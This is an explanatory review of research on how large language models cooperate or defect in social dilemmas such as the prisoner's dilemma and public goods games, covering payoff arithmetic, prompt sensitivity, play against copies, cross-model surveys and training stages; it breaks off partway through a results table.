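# Cooperation and defection in language models: how they weigh individual against collective interests, and what training changes

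## Social dilemmas, and how language models are tested and trained

In game theory, a game is any situation in which several players choose actions and each player's payoff depends on everyone's choices. A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. A player who cooperates gives up some of their own payoff to benefit the group, while one who defects benefits themselves but harms the group. Programmers who could each give time to a shared open-source project face such a dilemma, and so do neighbourhoods that could each pay towards something the whole city will use.

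Researchers have run experiments on people in these games since 1950. They now run them on large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They do this partly because companies have begun to use LLMs as agents that trade, negotiate and share resources with other agents, on behalf of users whose interests only partly coincide. The experiments test whether a model can recognize the conflict between its own payoff and the group's, and what it then does.

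### Two games with numbers

The best-known social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma, usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide, in separate cells, whether to confess. Four payoffs define the game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in social dilemmas, sets them at 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each cell in the table below gives the player's own payoff and then the other player's.

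| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 2 points and defecting earns 3. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting is therefore the dominant action, meaning that it earns a player more whatever the other does. If both players reason this way, each gets 1 point, though each would get 2 if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Cooperating instead of defecting lowers a player's own score by 1 point and raises the other player's by 2.

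To follow this argument, each player needs to know only their own payoffs and need not predict what the other will do, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Some related games require more reasoning. In Tewolde and colleagues' version of the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers are equal, both players receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives the lower number minus 2. Naming 4 is never worse than naming 5, and sometimes better. Once both players have ruled out 5, the same reasoning rules out 4 in favor of 3, and then 3 in favor of 2. A model that names 4 may be generous, or it may have stopped reasoning after ruling out 5.

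The public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. In a four-player version, each player starts with 100 points and can keep them or put them into a common pool. The pool doubles, and all four players share it equally, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, the pool grows from 400 to 800 and each player receives 200. If no one does, each keeps 100. If three contribute and one free-rides, taking a share without contributing, the pool grows from 300 to 600 and each player receives 150. The free-rider also keeps the original 100 and finishes with 250.

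| Number of others who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player contributes | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Player keeps the 100 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping the money pays 50 more in every column. In general, when n players equally share a pool multiplied by r, each point a player contributes returns r/n to that player and r to the group as a whole. The game is a social dilemma when r is above 1, so the group gains from contributions, and r/n is below 1, so the contributor loses. Here r is 2 and r/n is 0.5. If r were 5, each point would return 1.25 to the contributor, and individual and collective interests would no longer conflict.

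Experimenters can also vary the ratio r/n. *COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a study of how cooperation changes over the course of training, raises it from 0.4 to 0.8, which reduces a player's net loss per point contributed, 1 − r/n, from 0.6 to 0.2. Contributing still loses points in a single round at every ratio tested, so a player who cares only about their own points should ignore the change. A player who gives the group some weight should contribute more as the loss shrinks.

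Studies of cooperation often include games that do not meet the definition of a social dilemma. In the stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates, and the risk is that the partner will not. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer secures the benefit for everybody, so the best choice depends on whether someone else volunteers. A low cooperation rate in these games may reflect caution or poor coordination, which makes an average that pools them with the prisoner's dilemma harder to interpret.

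### What repetition changes

The reasoning so far concerns a one-shot game, which the players play only once. In a repeated game, they play many rounds and can respond to each other's past actions, so a player who defects in one round may lose the partner's cooperation in later rounds.

Suppose that after every round of the prisoner's dilemma there is a probability d of another round. Suppose too that the partner cooperates until the first defection and defects in every round after it, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. A player who always cooperates earns 2 in each round. The second round takes place with probability d, the third with probability d², and so on, which gives an expected total of 2 + 2d + 2d² + …, or 2/(1 − d). A player who defects at once earns 3 now and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 3 + d/(1 − d). Permanent punishment therefore sustains cooperation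 when

2/(1 − d) ≥ 3 + d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2d, so d must be at least 1/2. Tewolde and colleagues use d = 0.8 in their main experiments, where steady cooperation earns 10 points and immediate defection earns 7. At d = 0.25, defection earns more, with about 3.3 points compared with about 2.7 for cooperation.

The threat is credible because defecting is the best reply to a partner who has switched to permanent defection. The same arithmetic, with payoffs of 200, 250 and 100, gives a lower threshold of 1/3 for the four-player public goods game above. But punishment is less targeted in that game, because a player who stops contributing hurts the other contributors as well as the free-rider.

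Repeating a game makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because everyone defecting in every round is still an equilibrium, however likely another round is. Whether a model makes a mistake by defecting in a repeated game therefore depends on how its partner would have responded to cooperation.

If both players know which round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is the last, backward induction leads them to defect in every round. In a game of 100 rounds, nothing they do in round 100 can bring a later reward or punishment, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round 99, when cooperating can no longer secure cooperation in round 100, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Swistak (2025) states in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that when the players have common knowledge of the game's length, there is a single, inefficient equilibrium, as in the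 one-shot game. This result assumes ideal reasoners. John Nash, who commented on Flood and Dresher's experiment at the time, did not expect people to reach the equilibrium, because he thought they could not reason backwards through a hundred moves.

Experimenters who want cooperation to be a reasonable choice therefore don't specify which round will be the last. Liu and colleagues state in their prompts that there is a 99% chance of another round, and they record 200 rounds without disclosing that number.

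Tit-for-tat is milder than grim trigger, which never returns to cooperation after a defection. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. It did very well in the tournaments between computer programs that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980. A partner who defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperation scores 3 followed by 0, instead of the 2 followed by 2 from steady cooperation. The second of those rounds happens only with probability d, so defecting stops being advantageous when 2 + 2d reaches 3, which is again at d = 1/2. The strategy's weakness is that if one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating, and each player's average falls from 2 points a round to 1.5.

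### A trial with a language model

A trial begins with a prompt that sets out the rules. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma of Tewolde and colleagues, the model reads that it is playing a decision-making game with another player, that its objective is to maximize its total points, and that it can choose between A0 and A1. Four lines then give the payoffs, one for each combination of the players' choices. Most of the models must reason step by step before they answer. Each model answers with a pair of percentages, such as 100 for A1 and 0 for A0, and the researchers' program uses them as probabilities to draw the action.

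For the repeated version, the researchers also tell the model that the same players will meet again with a probability of 80% and that its partner will see its action. They include a record of what each player did in up to three recent rounds. The program works out the payoffs, updates this record and sends the next prompt. The model has no other memory of the game, so the researchers decide exactly how much of the past it can use.

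The actions have neutral labels such as A0 and A1 because a model that sees the words "cooperate" and "defect" might repeat what people usually write about the prisoner's dilemma without working through the payoffs. Models learn from such text, and a Google Scholar search for "prisoner's dilemma" in 2025 returned 62,000 results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Neutral labels remove the most obvious cue, but a model might still recognize the pattern of payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that familiarity may help explain why the models did best in the prisoner's dilemma.

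Studies that use the prisoner's dilemma differ in design. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) labels the options Blue and Yellow and has the model play 100 rounds, in one condition against a fixed opponent and in another against changing ones. The model must answer with only B or Y, so it cannot write out any reasoning, whereas the models in Liu and colleagues' study give a rationale before they choose. Differences between two studies' results can come from such details as easily as from the models.

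A language model normally picks its words at random according to probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can produce cooperation on one run and defection on the next. Researchers therefore repeat each trial. Liu and colleagues collected 20 answers for every one-shot decision and ran every repeated game five times, in 84 payoff settings across seven games.

Studies usually report the cooperation rate, the share of decisions in which the model chooses the cooperative action. Many also report collective welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs. In a public goods game with fixed payoffs, the cooperation rate determines collective welfare. Each contribution of 100 in the four-player example adds 100 to the group's total, so a cooperation rate of 50% means an average total of 600, midway between 400 with no contributions and 800 with full contributions. This doesn't hold in the volunteer's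 dilemma, where three volunteers each give up part of their payoff for a benefit that one could have supplied.

Results also depend on who plays whom. A model can play against copies of itself (self-play) or against different models (cross-play). When researchers compare two models in self-play, they change the player, its partners and the history they produce together, all at once. Liu and colleagues therefore add a separate test in which every model sees the same prepared record of past rounds and makes one decision.

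### Training stages

A finished model has gone through several kinds of training, and each can affect how it plays. Pretraining teaches it to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This produces a base model, which can continue a text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on examples of the desired responses. Preference optimization then moves the model towards responses that get higher ratings from people, or from a second model that imitates people's ratings. Reinforcement learning (RL) makes actions more likely when they earn more reward. The reward can come from such a rating model or from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. Developers rely heavily on automatic checks to produce reasoning models, which write out extended reasoning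 before they answer. The order and mixture of stages differ between developers, and the stages overlap, since much preference optimization uses RL. None of this training need involve a social dilemma, so a model's behaviour in one may well be a side effect of training for other purposes. Some developers release intermediate versions of their models, which allows Liu and colleagues to look for the stage at which behaviour changes. They compare a base model, an SFT version and a later version from each of seven model families.

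### What a cooperation rate mixes together

A model that cooperates in half of its decisions may have misread the payoffs and picked at random, in which case the 50% doesn't show how it weighs its own interest against the group's. A model can also understand the game and still choose at random. Tewolde and colleagues found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of their one-shot games. In some cases its written reasoning correctly identified the dominant action, but it still submitted a random mixture to "stay unpredictable". Unpredictability helps in rock-paper-scissors, but in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma it only loses points. A reader who saw only the cooperation rate could easily mistake this random play for generosity.

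A model that understands the dilemma may be disposed to cooperate, meaning that it accepts a lower payoff for the group's sake. To measure this disposition, researchers first need evidence that the model understands the dilemma. They then need to vary the stated goal, how much payoff the model gives up by cooperating, or who benefits.

Sustaining cooperation without being exploited is a further ability, and it shows only over many rounds. A model that always cooperates and one that plays tit-for-tat both have a cooperation rate of 100% in self-play. Against a partner who defects in all ten rounds of a match, the model that always cooperates scores 0 points and the partner scores 30. Tit-for-tat scores 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, while the partner scores only 12 in total. This ability to stop cooperating with a partner who keeps defecting, and so limit the loss, is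 called robustness against exploitation. It lowers the cooperation rate, but in this match it is clearly the better way to play.

The same caution applies to low cooperation rates. All the newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, defected almost without exception in the one-shot games. But the prompt had told them to maximize their own points, and defection does that in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The researchers acknowledge that their analysis assumes the points capture everything the player cares about, and that rational players ought to defect under that assumption.

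The result is good evidence that these models can find the dominant action and follow the stated goal, but weak evidence about what they would do with a different goal or none, even though almost none of their written reasoning mentioned the group's welfare or trust. The behaviour can still matter in practice, since a user may well give an agent such a goal. Tewolde and colleagues respond by changing the rules of the game, for instance with contracts and mediators, but keep the goal the same.

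Defection is less clearly correct when a model plays a copy of itself. Suppose the two copies choose the same action with probability p. The player's expected payoff is 2p if it cooperates and p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p, if it defects. Cooperation therefore has the higher expected payoff when p exceeds 3/4, and copies of one model given the same prompt may well agree more often than that. Defenders of defection reply that neither copy's choice causes the other's, so defecting still adds a point whatever the copy does. Philosophers have debated this case for decades, and both positions still have committed defenders, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The argument for cooperating depends on the player knowing that it faces a copy, and Tewolde and colleagues mention only "another player" in their prompts.

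## Whether models understand the game in front of them

To play a social dilemma with understanding, a model has to read the payoffs, keep track of past rounds, predict what its partner will do, and choose the action that best serves its goal. It can fail at any of these steps and still produce a believable cooperation rate, so researchers have tried to test the steps separately from the final choice.

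### Reading the rules and the record

The simplest test is to ask the model about the game. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) did this with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, which are now mainly of historical interest. In their repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player earns 5 points for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. The prompt used the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" and stated that the game would last 100 rounds and that the objective was to earn as many points as possible in the long run.

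Each model played three games against a partner who chose at random, and the researchers questioned it in every round. Some questions were about the rules, such as the lowest payoff a player can get in a round. Others were about the game so far, such as what a player did in round 5 or the running totals. The models answered most kinds of question correctly 80% to 100% of the time.

These scores partly reflect help from the prompt. In an earlier version, Llama 2 had to add up the points itself, and it did much worse on questions about the totals. The researchers then wrote the totals into the prompt, and the model's accuracy on those questions became almost perfect. A correct answer to them now shows only that the model can find a number in a text. None of the questions asks which action would earn more, which is the step that matters most in a dilemma.

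In the main experiment, each model played 100-round games against partners who cooperated at a fixed rate, whatever the model did. The rate ranged from 0 to 100% across partners, and the model could see the last ten rounds. If the partner cooperates with probability a, cooperating earns an average of 3a points per round, while defecting earns 5a + (1 − a), or 1 + 4a. Defecting is better by 1 + a points, so a model gives up the most points when it cooperates with the most cooperative partners.

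The models nevertheless cooperated more when their partners cooperated more. Llama 2 almost always defected against partners who cooperated up to 40% of the time, and switched to mostly cooperating once the partner's cooperation rate reached somewhere between 60% and 70%. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30% of the time with any partner who sometimes defected, but nearly always with one who never did. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate rose more gradually and never reached 100%.

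This doesn't prove that the models misunderstood the game. They were not told that the partner's cooperation rate was fixed, and cooperation can be sensible with a partner who might retaliate. A model that never defects against a steady cooperator also doesn't find out that defection would go unpunished.

A partner who always defects makes a cleaner test, since there is no cooperation to protect. Given the whole history, Llama 2 correctly switched to defection within about ten rounds. But it then drifted back, and after round 50 it cooperated every time, earning 0 points a round when defecting would have earned 1. Given only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. With either kind of history, GPT-3.5 settled at a cooperation rate of about 20% and Llama 3 kept defecting. Llama 2 could evidently use a short record but not a long one, which its good answers to individual questions had not revealed.

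### Predicting the partner and acting on the prediction

A model may also predict its partner's choices correctly but fail to act on the prediction. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) tested for this failure in GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Each game lasted ten rounds, the options had the neutral names F and J, and the model had to answer in a single letter.

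Researchers paired GPT-4 in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that one defection. To check whether it had missed the partner's change of behaviour, the researchers told it in advance what the partner would do in each round. GPT-4 then defected in all ten rounds. This was the right choice for a player who wants points, because defecting against a partner certain to cooperate earned 10 points and cooperating earned 8. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the cover story made little difference.

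So GPT-4's refusal to forgive is weak evidence of either misunderstanding or strategic reasoning. The evidence for strategic reasoning is weak because GPT-4 did not change its play in the last round or when the researchers varied the chance of further rounds. It did start cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

The battle of the sexes, a coordination game, gave clearer evidence of a gap. Two players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. Matching on one option gives them 10 and 7 points, matching on the other gives them 7 and 10, and if they don't match, both get nothing. People often solve this by taking turns. When the partner alternated between the options, GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite and matched only half the time. It averaged 5 points a round, but would have averaged 8.5 by following the partner's pattern.

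GPT-4 could predict its partner's alternating moves, however. When asked for the partner's next move, it answered correctly from round 5 as a player and from round 3 as an outside observer reading the same game. Selfishness can't explain why GPT-4 didn't alternate itself, because failing to do so lowered its own score.

The researchers then tried "social chain-of-thought" prompting, in which the model first predicts the partner's move and then uses that prediction to choose its own. With this prompt, GPT-4 began to alternate in round 5. They also had 195 people play both games, each against either the ordinary or the prompted version. In the battle of the sexes, people who faced the prompted version coordinated more often and scored higher (standardized effect on scores 0.74, 95% confidence interval 0.32 to 1.15). In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but the effect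 on people's scores was only 0.10 (−0.31 to 0.51), which is consistent with no effect.

The games' payoffs help explain this difference. In the battle of the sexes, a correct prediction of the partner's move determines the best move. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defection has the higher payoff whatever the partner does, so a better prediction gives a self-interested player no reason to cooperate. A better prediction can help only if the player cares about the partner or expects the partner to respond in later rounds.

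Models newer than GPT-4 also show a gap between predicting and acting. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in repeated two-action games with random payoffs against partners who mixed their actions in fixed proportions. The researchers trained a linear probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate those proportions from the model's internal activity just before it answered. They then worked out which action would be best if the estimate were right.

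Following the estimate found inside the model would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games. For Llama 3.1 70B, it would have captured 96.2% of the available improvement. Finding an estimate inside a model does not prove that the model treats it as a belief, but the gap between estimate and play also appeared when the researchers used the estimates that models stated in words.

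The models' preference for the letter A was part of the problem. They often gave the best action a probability above 90% when it was labeled A, but a much lower one when it was labeled B. Writing the decoded estimate into the prompt reduced this bias but did not reliably raise payoffs, so social chain-of-thought may not work as well in other games. Sobotka and colleagues found that, for the newer GPT-5.4 mini, the gap largely closed in games with two actions but reopened in games with three.

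*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) gave six models the instructions from human experiments, and its results point to a similar divide. Reasoning models did better than the others when they could work out the best move from the payoffs, but they had trouble inferring an opponent's strategy and adapting to it. A one-shot prisoner's dilemma requires only working out the best move, so doing well in it does not show that a model can play a repeated one well.

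### Playing against a copy

A model that faces a copy of itself can predict its partner by examining its own reasoning, because a player that has the same information and reasons in the same way will reach the same conclusion. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter developed this idea in 1983 and called it "superrationality". It is the extreme case of the earlier calculation for two copies, in which their choices always match, so both should cooperate.

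This argument gives even a player who cares only about its own points a reason to cooperate in a one-shot game, without any promise between the players. Critics again reply that choosing to cooperate does not cause the copy to cooperate.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how copies of the same model play against each other. They told each of 13 models that its counterpart was running the same model, showed it the payoffs and asked it to maximize its own reward. The copies played once, without communication or shared memory, in games with two to ten actions. The researchers rotated the action labels so that two copies could not appear to coordinate just by favouring the first option.

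They scored each pair's joint payoff on a scale from −1, the worst possible, to 1, the best possible. A score of 0 matches the worst Nash equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1 in five of the seven types of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and the battle of the sexes. Among the 11 smaller open models, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored 0.7 to 0.9 in the stag hunt and the public goods game. Most of the small models scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma.

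The Nash baseline is much easier to beat in some games than in others. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a pair together earns 2 if both defect, 3 if one cooperates and 4 if both do. The score therefore equals the cooperation rate, and two players who choose by coin toss get 0.5. The payoffs in the experiment differed, but in any such game a model can beat the baseline by cooperating for any reason, including confusion. The small models' positive scores in the prisoner's dilemma are therefore poor evidence that they reasoned about facing a copy.

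A better test would tell the same models that they faced someone other than a copy and compare the results, but Sinishaw and colleagues report no such comparison. Tewolde and colleagues' prompt mentioned only "another player", and the newest models in that study defected almost every time. GPT-5.6 Luna's partial cooperation suggests that knowing about the copy may matter, but the two studies used different models and prompts.

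Similar reasoning becomes a handicap in an anti-coordination game, where both players gain only if their actions differ. If each copy picks the first of two actions with probability x, their choices differ with probability 2x(1 − x), which is never more than one half. If both always make the same choice, they never succeed. Several small models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result.

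GPT-5.6 Luna, however, scored at least 0.86 in this game, which identical strategies could not achieve, so something must have distinguished its two copies. Sinishaw and colleagues write that the copies had no player number to break the tie, but they also describe one copy acting as Player 1 and the other as Player 2. If the copies could see these roles, one could take the first action and the other the second. The low scores would then reflect a failure to use the cue, not just the difficulty of playing against a copy.

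Models played worse in teams. The researchers formed two teams of two or three copies each, and left out Gemini and GPT because of the cost. With two actions, every model beat the baseline in a game that rewards both teams only if each reaches a target, but eight of the 11 scored below it in three of the other five types of game. The best score in the team version of the public goods game was only 0.25, by DeepSeek-R1 14B. With three actions, nearly all scores were below the baseline, plausibly because there are many more possibilities to consider. Three teammates can split between two actions in four ways, and among three actions in ten ways.

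### Familiar games in disguise

In all these tests, a model may recall a familiar game without working through its payoffs. Neutral labels are one precaution. The prompts in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* also leave out the game's name and the prison story.

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised tic-tac-toe with new rules that kept the underlying game the same, but the models often identified it anyway. They also played about equally well in the different versions, which suggests that their skill did not depend entirely on remembered positions.

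Choices in the prisoner's dilemma have proved more fragile. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) started with the named game and removed familiar features one at a time. It took out a hint about the equilibrium, replaced the story with a neutral task, and rescaled the payoffs without changing which action was better. The larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time in all these versions. But when the labels "Cooperate" and "Defect" became "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched to an erratic mixture of the two actions.

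So the near-total cooperation came from the words, not the payoffs. Familiarity with the game can also reduce cooperation. One of the four models cooperated only 2% of the time in the named game, but 100% of the time when the same payoffs appeared as a neutral task. It seems to have defected because it recognized the textbook problem. These results cast some doubt on the cooperation that Fontana and colleagues measured, since their prompt used the two loaded words throughout.

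Changing the payoffs so that the textbook answer is wrong tests a model's understanding of the game better than rewording it does. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) did this with 12 small open models. In one version of its ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation is the dominant action in every round. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds, but defected in 32% of the final rounds. In the ordinary game, defecting in the last round makes sense because the partner can no longer retaliate, but here it lost points. Three of the ten models with usable results made this last-round mistake.

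A bargaining game produced a similar result. One player offers the other a share of 100 points, and rejecting the offer normally leaves both with nothing. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that the responder got 40 points for rejecting an offer, and so should refuse anything lower. Only a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the one reasoning model in the study, did so consistently. Qwen3-32B began to refuse offers of up to 30, close to the level at which people typically refuse in the ordinary game, but it accepted 33 and 37. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points instead of a guaranteed 40. It did not respond to the rules at all, and memory of the usual experiment may not be the reason.

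Bin Tareaf also asked the models, outside the games, whether they could identify the experiment from its instructions. Their answers did not predict any of their behaviour in the games, so asking a model whether it knows a game is a poor way to detect memorized play.

Small changes in presentation can matter as much as familiarity. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation rate by 58 percentage points, from 85% to 27%, and Llama 3.1's by 40 points. Effects this large were not typical. In the three games with enough runs for significance tests, changes that added no information had a statistically significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to the prompt's content did in 56 of 111.

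A change of story is harder to judge, because it may give the player a legitimate reason to act differently. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) reports that GPT-4 cooperated in a one-shot dilemma between friends partly because it would have no later chance to repair the trust between them. The payoffs were those of a prisoner's dilemma, but a player who values the friendship has more at stake than the listed points.

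Evidence also suggests that models respond to the payoffs. *FAIRGAME* (2025) tested larger models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on harsh, standard and mild versions of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. On average, all of them defected more in the harsh version than in the mild one, although GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B distinguished little between the mild and standard versions. A fixed memorized answer would not produce this pattern.

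*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that models could not have succeeded through memorization in tournaments against new and partly random opponents. Success against such opponents counts against recall of particular sequences of moves. But a player can also do well against many unfamiliar opponents by following a well-known general rule such as tit-for-tat, without working out anything about them.

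For the newest models, the doubt is now more about whether they understand the game when they defect than when they cooperate. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected almost every time when the actions were labeled A0 and A1, so the word "defect" cannot have prompted them. They may have worked through the payoffs, or they may have recognized the pattern of numbers and given the textbook answer. Making cooperation the dominant action would help distinguish these explanations, but Bin Tareaf ran that test only on models small enough for a single consumer graphics card.

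## How much models cooperate, and how the stated goal changes it

The newest models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected almost every time in one-shot games. In a much larger survey, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers and measured cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which appear in both studies, cooperated 69% and 57% of the time in Affonso's survey. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because most of the survey's games last ten rounds rather than one.

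### A survey of 25 models

Affonso's 51,906 trials cover 38 games, including auctions, bargaining games and trust games. The study classes ten as cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three public goods games. The prompt gives the payoffs, the number of rounds and the full history of the match, and labels the options with neutral letters. The example prompt that Affonso prints lists the points for each outcome but states no goal, such as earning as many points as possible.

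The models performed similarly in games that mainly test reasoning. Their scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 for coordination and from 0.54 to 0.90 for what Affonso calls strategic depth. One of the strategic depth games is the beauty contest, in which each player names a number from 0 to 100 and whoever comes closest to a set fraction of the average, such as two-thirds, wins. To do well, a player has to judge how far the others will reason. Affonso measures how much the models differ by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which is 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. For the 25 published cooperation rates, it works out at about 0.5.

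Models with similar scores for strategic reasoning cooperate at very different rates, which suggests that differences in understanding are not the main reason for the differences in cooperation. However, a model could do well in a beauty contest and still misread a prisoner's dilemma. The rates also don't simply measure a general willingness to trust. GPT-5 Nano scored lowest on both trust and cooperation, but Llama 3.3 70B cooperated only 20% of the time and had one of the higher trust scores, 0.59.

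Two of the ten cooperation games are not social dilemmas. In the commons game, each player harvests up to 50 units from a stock of 100. Players keep what they harvest unless the total exceeds 70, in which case everyone gets nothing. The group does best by harvesting exactly 70, and at that point no player gains by taking more or less. Affonso treats a harvest well below the limit as best for the group, but under these rules it only leaves units unused. The El Farol bar game, in which a player benefits from going out only if fewer than 60% of the players go, is mainly a coordination problem. The published rates pool both games with the other eight.

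For comparison with people, Affonso cites two reviews of earlier experiments, in which people cooperated about 37% of the time in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas and contributed 37.7% of their money in public goods games. Both figures fall near the middle of the models' range. But a one-shot game is a poor baseline for models that play ten rounds. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* uses a closer baseline, an experiment with 100 rounds. People cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. Only the four larger Claude models were clearly above 56.1%, and they were playing against computer programs. Affonso therefore has no like-for-like comparison to support the statement that some models cooperate more than any representative human sample has.

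### Developers, model sizes and partners

Affonso concludes that a model's developer predicts its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability does. The supporting table gives only averages and ranges for each developer. In the published rates, the developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between models. But splitting the models into nine frontier models and 16 others, mostly cheaper and smaller, accounts for 36%.

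The two groups also faced different partners. The frontier models played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, once for each combination of game and program. The other 16 also played against each other and against themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8%. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training produces more cooperation in more capable models. But the difference in partners matters for this comparison, because Opus's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds and Haiku's in only 50%.

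Haiku cooperated 68.5% of the time after a partner cooperated and 5.1% of the time after a partner defected. If it had kept to those rates with partners as cooperative as Opus's, its cooperation rate in rounds after the first would have risen from about 37% to 51%, closing nearly half of the gap between the two models. This estimate is rough because a partner's cooperation depends partly on how the model has played.

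Comparing only the nine frontier models is fairer because they all faced fixed programs. The four Claude models cooperated between 69.0% and 71.5% of the time, the three OpenAI models between 23.0% and 53.7%, and the two Gemini models 35.7% and 56.2%. The Claude models still had the highest rates, although each model's rate is based on only 56 to 90 trials.

The cause of these differences is less certain. Affonso attributes them to the training that follows pretraining, and suggests that Anthropic's method, constitutional AI, may have a stronger and more consistent effect than other developers' methods. Constitutional AI trains a model on feedback that an AI gives according to written principles. But developers also differ in their pretraining data and in the size and design of their models. Affonso did not vary any of these, and acknowledges that observational data cannot identify the mechanism.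 Comparing versions of the same model before and after each stage of training would be a better test.

Affonso reports that cooperation in OpenAI's models fell over time from 50.3% to 1.5%, but this compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which belongs to a smaller class. Comparing models of the same class gives the following rates.

| Type of model | Cooperation rate, from older to newer |
|---|---|
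| OpenAI, mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% |
| OpenAI, full-size | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative, but its full-size models show no steady decline. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, while its Pro model became less so. From GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini, the defection rate rose from 49.7% to 93.7%, which is less than double. Affonso warns that a company making this switch would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but 33 is the factor by which cooperation fell from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano. Changes this large still mean that a company can't assume a new version will cooperate as the old one did.

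### The last round and the response to defection

Players can't retaliate after the last round, so behaviour in that round helps to distinguish cooperation for a later reward from cooperation for other reasons. In the experiments that Affonso cites, people cooperate in about 10% to 20% of last rounds. The table gives Affonso's results for six models, in percent.

| Model | All rounds | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
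|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2 | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 62.5 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 62.8 | 0.4 |
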